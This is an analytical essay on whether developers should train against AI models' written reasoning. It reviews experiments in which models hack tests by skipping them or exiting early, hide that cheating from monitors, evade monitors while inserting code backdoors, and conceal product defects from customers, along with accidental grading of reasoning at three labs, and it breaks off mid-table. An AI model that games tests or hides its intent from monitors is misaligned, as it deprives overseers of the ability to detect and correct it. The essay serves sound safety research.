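The original waiver was more generous. If one person reported an incident, everyone involved was protected, though accidents and crimes were never covered. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end what he called "blanket immunity" because the FAA believed it could no longer enforce its rules properly. Aviation organisations protested and Bond compromised. According to Eisenbraun, an advisory evaluation that year judged that the system had increased the flow of safety information, though the FAA's own answers about its benefits were largely negative. Pilots and the FAA both had something to gain from their answers,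 since pilots liked immunity and the FAA wanted to punish violations.

A federal statute bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The Board applies this bar to its analysis and its conclusion about the probable cause, but litigants may use its investigators' factual reports. The rule helps keep an investigation meant to prevent future accidents from becoming a dispute over who should pay damages.

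### What happened to reporting in Denmark

Denmark changed its protections for aviation incident reports twice within a few years. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of the reports. Christensen (2007), of the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

Parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reports confidential and barred prosecutors from using them against the people who filed them. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark submitted to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says that pilots' reports then rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, so the increase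 lasted.

The same law made it illegal not to report. Some of the increase must have come from this new duty, and the Danish figures do not distinguish its effect from that of immunity. Part of the increase may also have been a recovery from an earlier drop. If pilots' reports fell by half after 1997 and stayed there until the law changed, a 75% increase would have left them slightly below their 1996 level.

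The most dramatic figures come from Danish air traffic control. GAIN Working Group E, an international group that promoted the sharing of aviation safety information, says that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before. But the 15 earlier reports all seem to have concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together. Controllers filed 40 to 50 reports of that kind in the first year, so the comparable increase is about threefold. Most of the other reports described events that controllers had not previously reported. Those reports may have been useful, but the 65-fold increase in the total does not show an equal increase in candor.

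Danish immunity has limits much like the American ones. A controller must report within 72 hours, and the law does not protect anyone who caused an accident, committed sabotage or was negligent because of drink or drugs.

A Dutch case suggests that prosecution can discourage reporting. In 1998 an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Moxon reports a claim by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, that the prosecution led to a 50% fall in reporting. FlightGlobal gives a similar account, citing the Dutch air traffic agency.

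*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), a healthcare article, says that every system that moved to confidentiality had a huge increase in reports. One of its two examples appears to come from Peter Nørbjerg, who is also GAIN's source on the Danish controllers, so the article adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

The declines in Denmark and the Netherlands are more convincing than the Danish increase because neither coincided with a new duty to report. They are before-and-after comparisons of single countries, without a control group, and the organisations that supplied the figures wanted more protection for reporters. But both are evidence that exposure can make reports much rarer, and the effect looks larger than any Shuman and Weiner found among patients. This may be because pilots and controllers know the rules on reporting and could lose their licences.

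### Where the training ban fits

The training ban is more like these rules than the exclusionary rule, because the developer obtains the model's reasoning lawfully. The ban's advocates want to keep that reasoning informative, much as Stevens wanted patients to be able to speak frankly with their therapists.

The ban is structured most like the aviation scheme. When a pilot reports a hazard, NASA passes it on and the FAA fixes it without using the report to punish the pilot. Likewise, under the milder industry rule, a developer who reads that an agent plans to skip its tests can repair the task and leave the reasoning out of the score. Mowshowitz's stricter rule would also forbid the repair, and an equivalent rule in aviation would defeat the purpose of collecting reports.

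But applying aviation's exceptions to the training ban would remove much of its protection. Pilots lose the waiver if they break a rule deliberately, and an agent that writes out a plan to skip every test is acting deliberately, as far as that word applies to a model. Regulators probably lose few reports through this exception, because pilots have little reason to volunteer deliberate violations. Models, however, do write out such plans, and these are the disclosures developers most want to keep. The therapist's privilege is a better match, since it can cover a patient's admission that she meant to do harm.

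The biggest difference is that training can change what a model discloses even if the model doesn't anticipate any consequences. Shuman and Weiner's finding weakens the case for the therapist's privilege, because a law that most patients had never heard of can hardly have made them more candid, but the same objection doesn't work against the training ban.

Secret violations also affect patients and models differently. If a therapist secretly passed notes to the police, patients would keep talking until they found out. If a grader accidentally penalises a model's reasoning during training, the reasoning could become less candid even if nobody tells the model. Announcing a ban therefore won't preserve the signal if the developer applies it carelessly.

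Stevens's argument against case-by-case exceptions is also weaker for AI models. He wanted certainty because patients try to predict what a court will do, whereas a model that makes no such predictions would be affected only by the training that an exception actually allowed. The penalties might still do a lot of damage, but uncertainty about when developers might apply them would not add to it. The argument would regain its force if models began to hold back in anticipation of penalties, as Korbak and colleagues think they may.

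The legal evidence is a better guide to how the developer's staff will behave than to how the model will. An engineer who discovers that a grader has been reading the model's reasoning by mistake has to decide whether to report it, much like a pilot who has entered the wrong airspace. The aviation evidence suggests that an engineer who promptly reports an honest mistake should not be penalized, even if the company should face a consequence for a first leak, as Ginsburg's reasoning implies. It also suggests that the report should go to someone outside the team that made the mistake. Otherwise the company may discover fewer leaks, and more models will go through training with reasoning that looks reliable but isn't.

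## Experiments that penalised a model's written reasoning

In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment in which its researchers trained two copies of a model, one with a penalty for suspicious reasoning and one without. Other groups have since tried similar penalties on other models and tasks, and a few have found conditions under which the reasoning stays informative.

### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

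In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first measured how much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning. They used a training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, in which two tricks had spread through nearly all of the coding tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the tests to be skipped. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could search for instances of each trick and count how many a monitor had caught.

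| Trick | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

These percentages are the monitor's recall, the share of real cases that it flags. They cover only two hacks that OpenAI's staff already knew about, so they may overstate how well the monitor would detect a hack that nobody had noticed. Staff and the monitor found the early exit at about the same time, but the monitor found the skipped tests first.

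For the penalty experiment, the researchers used a less advanced reasoning model and made cheating easy to measure. They instructed the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed every test but failed at least one after they restored the original tests. This measure misses other ways to cheat, such as writing the expected answers into the code, so the true rate may have been higher.

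One copy of the agent was rewarded for passing the tests. It cheated increasingly often during training and wrote openly about doing so. Halfway through, a GPT-4o monitor that read only its reasoning caught almost every case. The other copy was rewarded only if it passed the tests and the monitor found nothing suspicious in its reasoning. It cheated less than the first and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Researchers call this obfuscation, meaning that misbehaviour continues but no longer shows in the signal they are watching.

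The signal-preservation rationale depends on evidence that training against a signal makes it less informative. Shuman and Weiner's survey suggested that most patients would go on confiding in therapists without a legal privilege, but OpenAI's agent almost entirely stopped disclosing its cheating in its written reasoning once that reasoning was penalised. The penalty also reduced cheating, a benefit that a ban would forgo.

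A developer could instead leave training alone and use the monitor to filter attempts afterwards. To test this, the researchers had each agent attempt a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent's accepted attempts included more honest solutions than the unpenalised agent's, and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalised agent's accepted attempts, while it stayed low among the unpenalised agent's. But by the middle of training, the unpenalised agent cheated so much, and admitted it so consistently, that the monitor often rejected all 32 of its attempts.

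A developer that stopped training in time would therefore have had a better agent that was just as safe. Baker and colleagues could tell when to stop only because they had built tasks where they could detect cheating without the monitor. On ordinary tasks, a developer would see suspicious reasoning disappear and might well conclude that the cheating had stopped. This is mainly why they recommend not applying training pressure to the chain of thought and accepting what they call a monitorability tax, such as releasing a slightly weaker model or one that costs more to run. OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise or clean up the reasoning for users who want to see it, so that developers don't have to train the original model to make its reasoning presentable.

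The experiment exaggerates how easily a developer would be fooled in practice, because anyone who looked at the agent's edits would have noticed many of these hacks. Baker and colleagues deliberately hid the edits from the monitor to find out how a penalty affects the reasoning's value as evidence. They expect more capable models to carry out more complicated hacks without writing about them, but they did not show this.

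Later work has found similar failures. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models consistently learned to hack despite a penalty from a language-model judge. They finished training only slightly better at the real task than when they started, and much worse than a model trained without hacking. Penalties based on probes worked no better.

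### Why a penalty can favour silence

An invented example shows how a penalty can produce this result. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests half the time, earning 0.5 on average, while a hack always earns 1 before any penalty. The monitor flags 95% of the hacks that the reasoning mentions. It flags only 10% of silent hacks, which the reasoning doesn't mention, and it never flags an honest attempt. Each flag subtracts one point, so a flagged hack earns nothing, much as in OpenAI's experiment.

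| Attempt | Score without a penalty | Chance of a flag | Average score with a penalty of 1 | Penalty needed to make honesty pay better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | |
| Stated hack | 1 | 95% | 0.05 | More than 0.53 |
| Silent hack | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | More than 5 |

Without a penalty, stated and silent hacks receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour silence. With a penalty of 1, a silent hack receives the most reward and a stated hack the least. A penalty deters a hack only when the penalty multiplied by the chance of a flag exceeds 0.5, the extra reward a hack receives over an honest attempt before any penalty. Any penalty between 0.53 and 5 therefore deters stated hacks, which a developer can see, but still rewards silent hacks more than honest attempts.

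A penalty of 6 works only if the monitor almost never flags honest attempts. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, the penalty has to exceed 10. If it flags honest attempts as often as silent hacks, no penalty works. The required penalty is also higher on harder tasks. If honest attempts succeed only a tenth of the time, it has to exceed 9 even with no false alarms. *PROVE* (2026), which studies AI agents that approve each other's work without checking it, describes two related difficulties. The right penalty depends on success rates that change during training, and a large penalty lets a few rare events dominate the variation in scores that the model learns from.

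The example also shows why a monitor's overall accuracy can mislead. If 99% of a model's hacks are stated at the start of training, this monitor catches about 94% of all hacks. A monitor that caught a random 70% of every kind of hack would catch fewer at that point but work better as a penalty, because every kind of hack would then earn 0.3 on average and honesty would earn the most. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* found this pattern in its experiments, where penalties from real monitors gave worse results than penalties from simulated monitors that were less accurate but made their mistakes independently.

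In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) start from the standard economic result that rare inspections can deter people if fines are high enough. A person's wealth limits the fine, but an AI developer sets the training score and can make the penalty as large as it likes. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can then deter every type of agent, provided that evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will come.

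However, a higher penalty won't stop an agent that can erase the evidence. In the example, the monitor would never catch a silent hack. The developer would then have to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains by cheating. If engineers repaired the task so that a hack earned only 0.4, honesty would earn the most even without a penalty.

In December 2026, *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* applied similar reasoning to agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose points when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training favours agents that treat the rule as an obstacle rather than a clue to what its writers wanted. More training can then make an agent less safe by making it better at avoiding the monitor. A better monitor helps, but may not help enough.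 If the monitor in the example caught 40% of silent hacks instead of 10%, those hacks would still earn an average reward of 0.6.

According to the same analysis, training can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model finds excuses for what it is about to do, even when nobody scores the reasoning. An agent that persuades itself that a rule doesn't apply will break the rule and get the reward for doing so. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found something similar, using a judge model that rated reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Motivated reasoning increased on every task as training led models away from the written principles they were supposed to follow. A ban on penalising reasoning would not prevent this. But the judge, which was given those principles, could still detect the increase, so the reasoning still had some value as evidence.

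### Which behaviour the model tries first

An analysis of incentives shows which behaviour would get the most reward, but a model may not learn that behaviour, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model does in some attempt. If the model never hacks a task without mentioning the hack in its written reasoning, training can't reinforce that behaviour.

Suppose, as a crude model of training, that each round multiplies a behaviour's frequency in proportion to its average score. In the example, the ratio of silent hacks to honest attempts then grows 1.8-fold each round. Silent hacks become as common as honest attempts after about 12 rounds if they start at one per thousand honest attempts, or about 24 if they start at one per million. Meanwhile, the ratio of stated hacks to honest attempts falls tenfold each round, so for a while the model seems to be giving up cheating.

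The model can also learn to solve the tasks properly before silent hacks become common. If an honest attempt earns 0.95 by then, training no longer favours a silent hack, which earns 0.9. Two training runs with the same rewards could therefore end differently because one model found a silent hack early and the other learned the task first.

This would explain why OpenAI's penalty helped at first and caused trouble later. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) saw the same sequence on simple programming problems. When a monitor's verdict counted toward the training score, their model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to hacking and evaded the monitor. They had first trained the model briefly on examples of hacked code so that it would try to cheat. A short experiment,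 or one in which the model never tries cheating covertly, could easily make a penalty look safe.

### When a penalty leaves the reasoning informative

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training starts, whether it will make a model's written reasoning less informative. They split the training score into a part that depends only on the model's output and a part that depends only on the text of its reasoning. The two parts conflict if text that scores well cannot describe the thinking needed for a high-scoring output. A penalty for mentioning cheating puts them in conflict when the task rewards cheating, because the model can score well on both parts only by cheating and writing about something else.

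Other rewards for reasoning don't create this conflict. A model rewarded for reasoning in capital letters could still write that it was about to skip the tests. The DeepMind researchers call this reward orthogonal. Rewards can also be aligned, as when a model gets points for sound reasoning steps and those steps help it reach the right answer.

The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, one about inserting hidden flaws in code and the other about tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may be why there was little obfuscation in some earlier experiments with penalties.

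This suggests that a total ban on scoring reasoning is broader than necessary. It would forbid scoring reasoning for capital letters, for example, which would do no harm. The evidence also suggests that penalising a model for mentioning test-skipping is fairly safe once skipping tests no longer increases its reward. But a developer who was sure that skipping went unrewarded would hardly need the penalty. Developers most want to penalise bad reasoning on tasks they have not managed to fix, which is where the penalty does the most damage.

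How much a model needs its written reasoning also matters. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* describes an attempt to train Sonnet 3.7 to reason through a harmful task without alerting a monitor. The model had to solve programming-contest problems while inserting a backdoor, a flaw that makes the program give a wrong answer on some rare input. The researchers trained three versions, rewarding each for backdoors that worked and escaped a monitor, but the monitors differed in what they could see. The researchers then allowed each version between 512 and about 16,000 tokens of reasoning and checked whether more reasoning led to more successful backdoors.

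| Monitor used in training | Effect of more reasoning on undetected backdoors |
|---|---|
| Saw only the final code | Success rose with almost every doubling |
| Saw the reasoning and the code | Success rose at first, then levelled off |
| Two monitors, one of each kind, either of which could raise the alarm | No benefit |

When a single monitor read everything, the model seems to have learned to make it classify a visible flaw as harmless. The flaws in the code were no subtler, since a monitor that saw only the code still caught them. When both monitors were used together, extra thinking did not help the model write better backdoors, even though Anthropic had made evasion as easy as it could. It had first trained the model on reasoning rewritten to look innocent, then rewarded it for evading the same monitors that would later test it.

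The result fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between a model's need to reason in writing and its propensity to do so. OpenAI's penalty removed only a habit of announcing simple edits. A good backdoor takes more thought, and Sonnet 3.7 could not both write out that thinking and hide it. Monitoring may therefore remain most reliable for the misbehaviour that is hardest to carry out, which is reassuring if the worst misbehaviour is also the hardest. This may change as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

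The result also doesn't show that penalties are safe. Anthropic used several orders of magnitude less computing power than it would use to train a commercial model, and it states that the experiment gives no significant evidence against the industry's practice of keeping such monitors out of training. A model may fail to learn something just because training was too short. The version trained against one monitor also learned to get past it, which is what the ban is meant to prevent.

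### Rewarding informative reasoning

If penalties reward a model for leaving things out of its reasoning, developers could also reward it for candour. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that helps predict the model's output. They used mutual information, written I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. It measures how much better someone can predict the output from the prompt and the reasoning than from the prompt alone.

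To estimate it, the researchers have the model attempt each problem 16 times. For each attempt, they calculate how likely the model was to produce its output given the reasoning it had just written. They then compare that with the average likelihood of the same output given the reasoning from all 16 attempts:

estimate = log [ p(output | its own reasoning) ÷ average p(output | reasoning from each attempt) ]

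Suppose the model submits a hack that had a likelihood of 80% after its own reasoning but an average likelihood of 20% across all 16. The ratio is 4, so the attempt earns a bonus. If the reasoning before a hack looks just like the reasoning before an honest answer, the ratio is about 1 and its logarithm is about 0, so there is no bonus.

The earlier example shows why this can help. If the penalty stays at 1 and reasoning that predicts the output earns a bonus of 0.5, a candid honest attempt earns 1, a stated hack earns 0.55, and a silent hack, which gets no bonus, still earns 0.9. The honest attempt therefore earns the most reward. The bonus would not be enough without the monitor, because a stated hack would then earn 1.5 and the model would cheat and admit it.

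Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used the programming problems, hard maths problems where any negative number counted as correct, and a task of translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where anything that compiled counted as correct. With only the task reward and the monitor's penalty, the model learned to hack all three tasks and hide it. When the researchers added the bonus, the model stopped hacking on the programming problems, never started on the maths problems, and hacked less on the Lean task. On programming and maths, the monitor ended up about as accurate as it did when the researchers used correct labels to reward reasoning that led it to the right verdict.

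A judge model also scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for readability and completeness. Readability scores were close to 4 under every training method, but completeness scores ranged from 0.8 to 3.3. Training with the bonus produced the highest completeness score on all three tasks. A developer that checks only whether people can follow a model's reasoning could therefore miss important omissions.

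The method's obvious weakness is that a model could collect the bonus while hiding a hack. Information about the output is the sum of information about whether it is a hack and information about everything else in it, so disclosing everything else could be enough. The model could also repeat its answer in its reasoning, which makes the answer easy to predict without explaining it.

To see whether a model would try this, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions. It wrote its answer at least twice in 3.8% of its chains of thought when given no hint about the bonus, and in 55.1% when told that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. They conclude that current models don't meaningfully game the bonus, since the bonus rose only slightly and few attempts showed an explicit intention to exploit it. That fairly describes the results,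 but the increase in repeated answers suggests that models that understand their training better could game the bonus more.

A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), uses the bonus to repair reasoning that has already become less informative. One test used a customer-support model that researchers had taught to conceal product defects and then trained on documents describing a monitor that reads its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor detected concealment. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, and nobody penalised the model for what it wrote, yet its reasoning became harder to interpret while it continued to deny defects. After 700 steps of training with the new objective, the model denied defects in 24.5% of cases, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials.

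This model's reasoning became less candid after it learned that a monitor existed and what would happen if it was caught. That is more like a patient's caution than the effect of ordinary training pressure, and a ban on training with oversight signals would not have prevented it. Researchers had set up the situation artificially, but the result gives some support to Korbak and colleagues' worry that models may hold back even without a penalty.

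Bakker and Anwar (2026), two of the paper's authors, say that the objective avoids training against the monitor because it uses no monitor and no labels. They are right, and the objective fits the purpose of the ban, but it scores the model's reasoning, so Mowshowitz's rule would forbid it. If the results hold for much larger models, they would be a good reason to define the ban by its effect on the signal rather than by whether anything scores the chain of thought.

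A different approach uses the monitor's verdict in training without encouraging the model to hide its hacks. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model keep its reward when a monitor detects a hack, but confine what it learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The model gains nothing by concealing a hack, because it gets the same reward whether or not it states the hack in its reasoning. In their experiments, this removed hacks, including some that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

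### What grading the output does to the reasoning

The ban assumes that developers can grade what a model does without affecting the reasoning it writes beforehand. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tested this in simple environments by penalising models for certain content in their final output, such as mentioning that they had completed a task by cheating. The penalty did not apply to the reasoning, but the models stopped mentioning the cheating there too, even though it was relevant to the task.

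This could happen in at least two ways. One is through the shared weights that Korbak and colleagues warned about. The other arises because a model writes its answer after its reasoning, and innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to an innocent-looking answer. When the answer scores well, training also strengthens the reasoning that led to it. Researchers have tried to block both routes with some success, but not in every setting.

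Reasoning can become less informative even if the developer penalises nothing. On the maths and Lean tasks, Anwar and colleagues first trained their models on the task reward alone. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply as the models learned to produce plausible reasoning followed by a hack, and it fell further when they added the monitor's penalty. DeepMind's distinction between conflicting and harmless rewards does not explain the first drop, since nothing was scoring the reasoning at that stage. Accuracy probably dropped because the hacks required no reasoning. A model that can always answer with a negative number doesn't need its reasoning to reach that answer, so training does not reward it for keeping the two connected.

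Standard training methods can put pressure on a model's reasoning in ways that developers may not think of as a penalty. Many penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, partly to keep its writing readable. The earlier version seldom wrote about cheating, so a model that now writes about it is penalised. Researchers who trained open models on coding problems with known loopholes found that this penalty made hacks that the reasoning didn't mention more common. When they applied the penalty only to the final code, the rate of these hacks roughly halved. Baker and colleagues list other possible sources of pressure, such as penalising long reasoning or asking users which answer they prefer after showing them a summary of the reasoning. They expected these to do less damage than a direct penalty but did not measure their effects.

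OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes earlier in development. It found that models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing anything down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. These abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, since a model may be able to hide its reasoning but never do so. Still, the findings led OpenAI to expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

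Some researchers doubt that the line between outputs and reasoning is principled. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour and sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for a model's internal workings. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to penalising bad outputs, because this also rewards misbehaviour that looks good. The essay tentatively favours using some monitors in training and keeping others for evaluation.

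Spillover from outputs strengthens Nanda's objection, because it means that grading outputs and grading reasoning both put pressure on the reasoning, though to different degrees. The difference can still be large. OpenAI's penalty took a monitor from catching nearly every case to catching almost none, and on all three of Anwar and colleagues' tasks, a direct penalty did more damage than the task reward alone. A developer has to grade outputs to train a useful model, but it can usually avoid grading the reasoning. Even if it never grades the reasoning, it still needs to check regularly whether its monitors would notice cheating, using tasks where it can detect the cheating another way.

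## Reasoning graded by accident at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

A grader is often a language model that receives the transcript of an attempt and returns a score, so a developer that bans graders from reading a model's reasoning has to make sure the transcript leaves out the chain of thought. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each failed to do this at least once. Their accidents show how well the ban works when nobody means to break it, and what reasoning looks like after graders have read it in real training runs.

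### Anthropic's faults

Anthropic reported in a risk update that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training score in about 8% of episodes (attempts at a task). The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it. According to Redwood Research, it was confined to tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

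A separate, earlier fault had also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders. It occurred in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, but these were concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood thinks they could still have affected the model's behaviour. Before that, graders had seen Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. The Opus 4 case is weak evidence of carelessness, since an engineer can hardly break a rule that the company has not settled on. The other two cases are harder to excuse, because Anthropic found the small fault in Opus 4.6 and a larger one of the same kind still got through.

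It is unclear how much the accidents changed the models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but does not think the accidents are the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the output, which graders are supposed to see, and they do not distinguish strongly between the output and the space set aside for reasoning. Grading the output may therefore have shaped the reasoning more than the accidents did.

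Redwood also worried that later models could pick up the habit of leaving things out of their reasoning, even if their own graders never saw it, because developers sometimes start a model's training with reasoning written by an older model.

### OpenAI's disclosure

Redwood's post on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic with several GPT-5 models. It found the mistake by building a system that automatically detects when graders can read the reasoning and running it on earlier training runs. The praise had been based on how candid OpenAI's models seemed and on reports that staff were working hard at the problem, neither of which could rule out a mistake that nobody had yet looked for.

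GPT-5.4 Thinking was one of the affected models. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March, about two months before the disclosure. In a post about whether models can control what their reasoning shows, Korbak, Carroll and Baker announced that OpenAI would report this ability for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also mentioned the company's "ongoing commitment" to not putting optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning of its frontier models. The commitment was probably sincere, but it did not match what the software was doing, because graders had read GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning in about 1.5% of the attempts in the affected part of its training.

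OpenAI then investigated whether the exposure had done any harm and shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the main tests.

OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. If graders had been marking models down for what they wrote in their reasoning, the two sets of scores should have differed. OpenAI found no effect that it could easily measure. It also tracked a monitorability score across the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

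OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments to see how much of this training it takes to change the reasoning. All but one of the experiments graded the reasoning in more attempts than the accident had in any released model, and these amounts were not enough to change the properties the researchers were tracking.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The monitorability score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2025. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that cannot read French cannot use reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning is honest.

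To calculate the score, they multiply two rates:

monitorability = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone)

Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts. A monitor flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 honest attempts. Its score is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. One that never flags anything would classify 900 of the 1,000 attempts correctly but score zero. One that flags everything also scores zero.

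Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score does not change just because cheating becomes rarer or more common. This makes it useful for comparing a model before and after training, since training usually changes how often the model cheats. Guan and colleagues say that their monitors seldom raise false alarms, so in practice the score is often close to the share of real cases they catch.

They also need to know the truth without relying on the monitor, and they use three kinds of test to establish it. In an intervention test, they change the prompt and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, they tell an agent that it will not be released if it knows too much about cybersecurity. If it then does worse on a cybersecurity question, the monitor should find signs in the reasoning that it failed on purpose. A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths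 problem that requires a particular theorem, and checks whether the monitor can find one of those solutions in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, the result itself reveals what the agent did. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes all the tests anyway, the agent must have tampered with something.

Guan and colleagues deliberately damaged some models' reasoning by penalising it during training, and their tests detected the damage. A flat score across the affected stages is therefore evidence that the accidents did not have a large, general effect. In April 2026 the same group released most of the test data and the code for the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Outsiders can use these to check a developer's results if the developer lets them read the model's raw reasoning.

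### A rare disclosure could still disappear

Redwood Research broadly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by news of the accident. The remaining concern is mostly about things a model mentions very rarely.

The reviewer described a scenario consistent with everything OpenAI published. In 0.1% of the affected attempts, the model writes in its reasoning that it wants power for itself. The grader gives those attempts a worse score and ignores the reasoning in all the others. During training, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it.

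These attempts would make up 1.5% of 0.1% of the total, which is 0.0015%, or about one in 67,000. The review gives 0.015% because of a multiplication error. The correct figure makes the scenario look a little less threatening. The reviewer argues that OpenAI uses so much reinforcement learning that even 0.015% of it could exceed the training in almost any published study of how fast reasoning degrades. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, 0.0015% would be 150 million tokens instead of 1.5 billion, which is still a lot of text. The 0.015% figure is correct for another case in the review, in which seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the affected grader's scores.

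But being rare does not by itself protect a disclosure from training. Suppose the grader halves the score of any attempt that mentions the goal. Because it handles only 1.5% of attempts, mentioning the goal would lower an attempt's score by 0.75% on average. In the crude model of training from the previous section, where each round multiplies a behaviour's frequency in proportion to its score, mentions of the goal would become half as common after about 90 rounds, whether they began in one attempt in ten or one in a thousand. In practice, such a slight pressure might be lost in the noise, especially if few attempts in each round mention the goal.

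OpenAI's tests would probably miss such a change. The comparison between graders is too coarse because its baseline was the normal disagreement between graders with slightly different prompts. The reviewer thinks those graders might disagree about 3% of the time. An extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would not stand out, let alone a change in one score in a thousand.

The monitorability score has a different problem. It measures how well a monitor can predict what an agent does, but in the scenario the model only stops mentioning a goal and does nothing unusual. If it later acted on that goal, its reasoning might well reveal the action, and the reviewer expects monitoring to catch such actions about as well as before. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model had a dangerous goal. Guan and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that they cannot measure how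 detectable some misbehaviour is if the model hardly ever does it. They use neutral tests partly to fill this gap, and results on those tests do seem to correlate with results on the misbehaviour tests.

The reviewer guessed that there was about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. OpenAI's staff thought this was unlikely for reasons they could not share. They may have read enough transcripts to know that the model never wrote such things. They also could not publish how much reinforcement learning they had used, because the figure is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would need that figure more than any other to judge the risk. The reviewer wrote that the evidence looks very reasonable to someone who trusts OpenAI to have resolved the unknowns honestly, but it would not convince anyone who assumes that the company reported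 only what helped its case.

### Google's measurement

Google's accident produced clearer evidence of harm, but in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning, and Google later analysed the run to estimate the effect of grading the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

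The share of the model's reward hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

The 26% measures signs of hacking, and Google does not present it as a count of hacks. If we treat it as a count, we can work out what happened to each kind of hack. The table starts from 1,000 hacks.

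| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated hacks | 888 | 801 | Down 10% |
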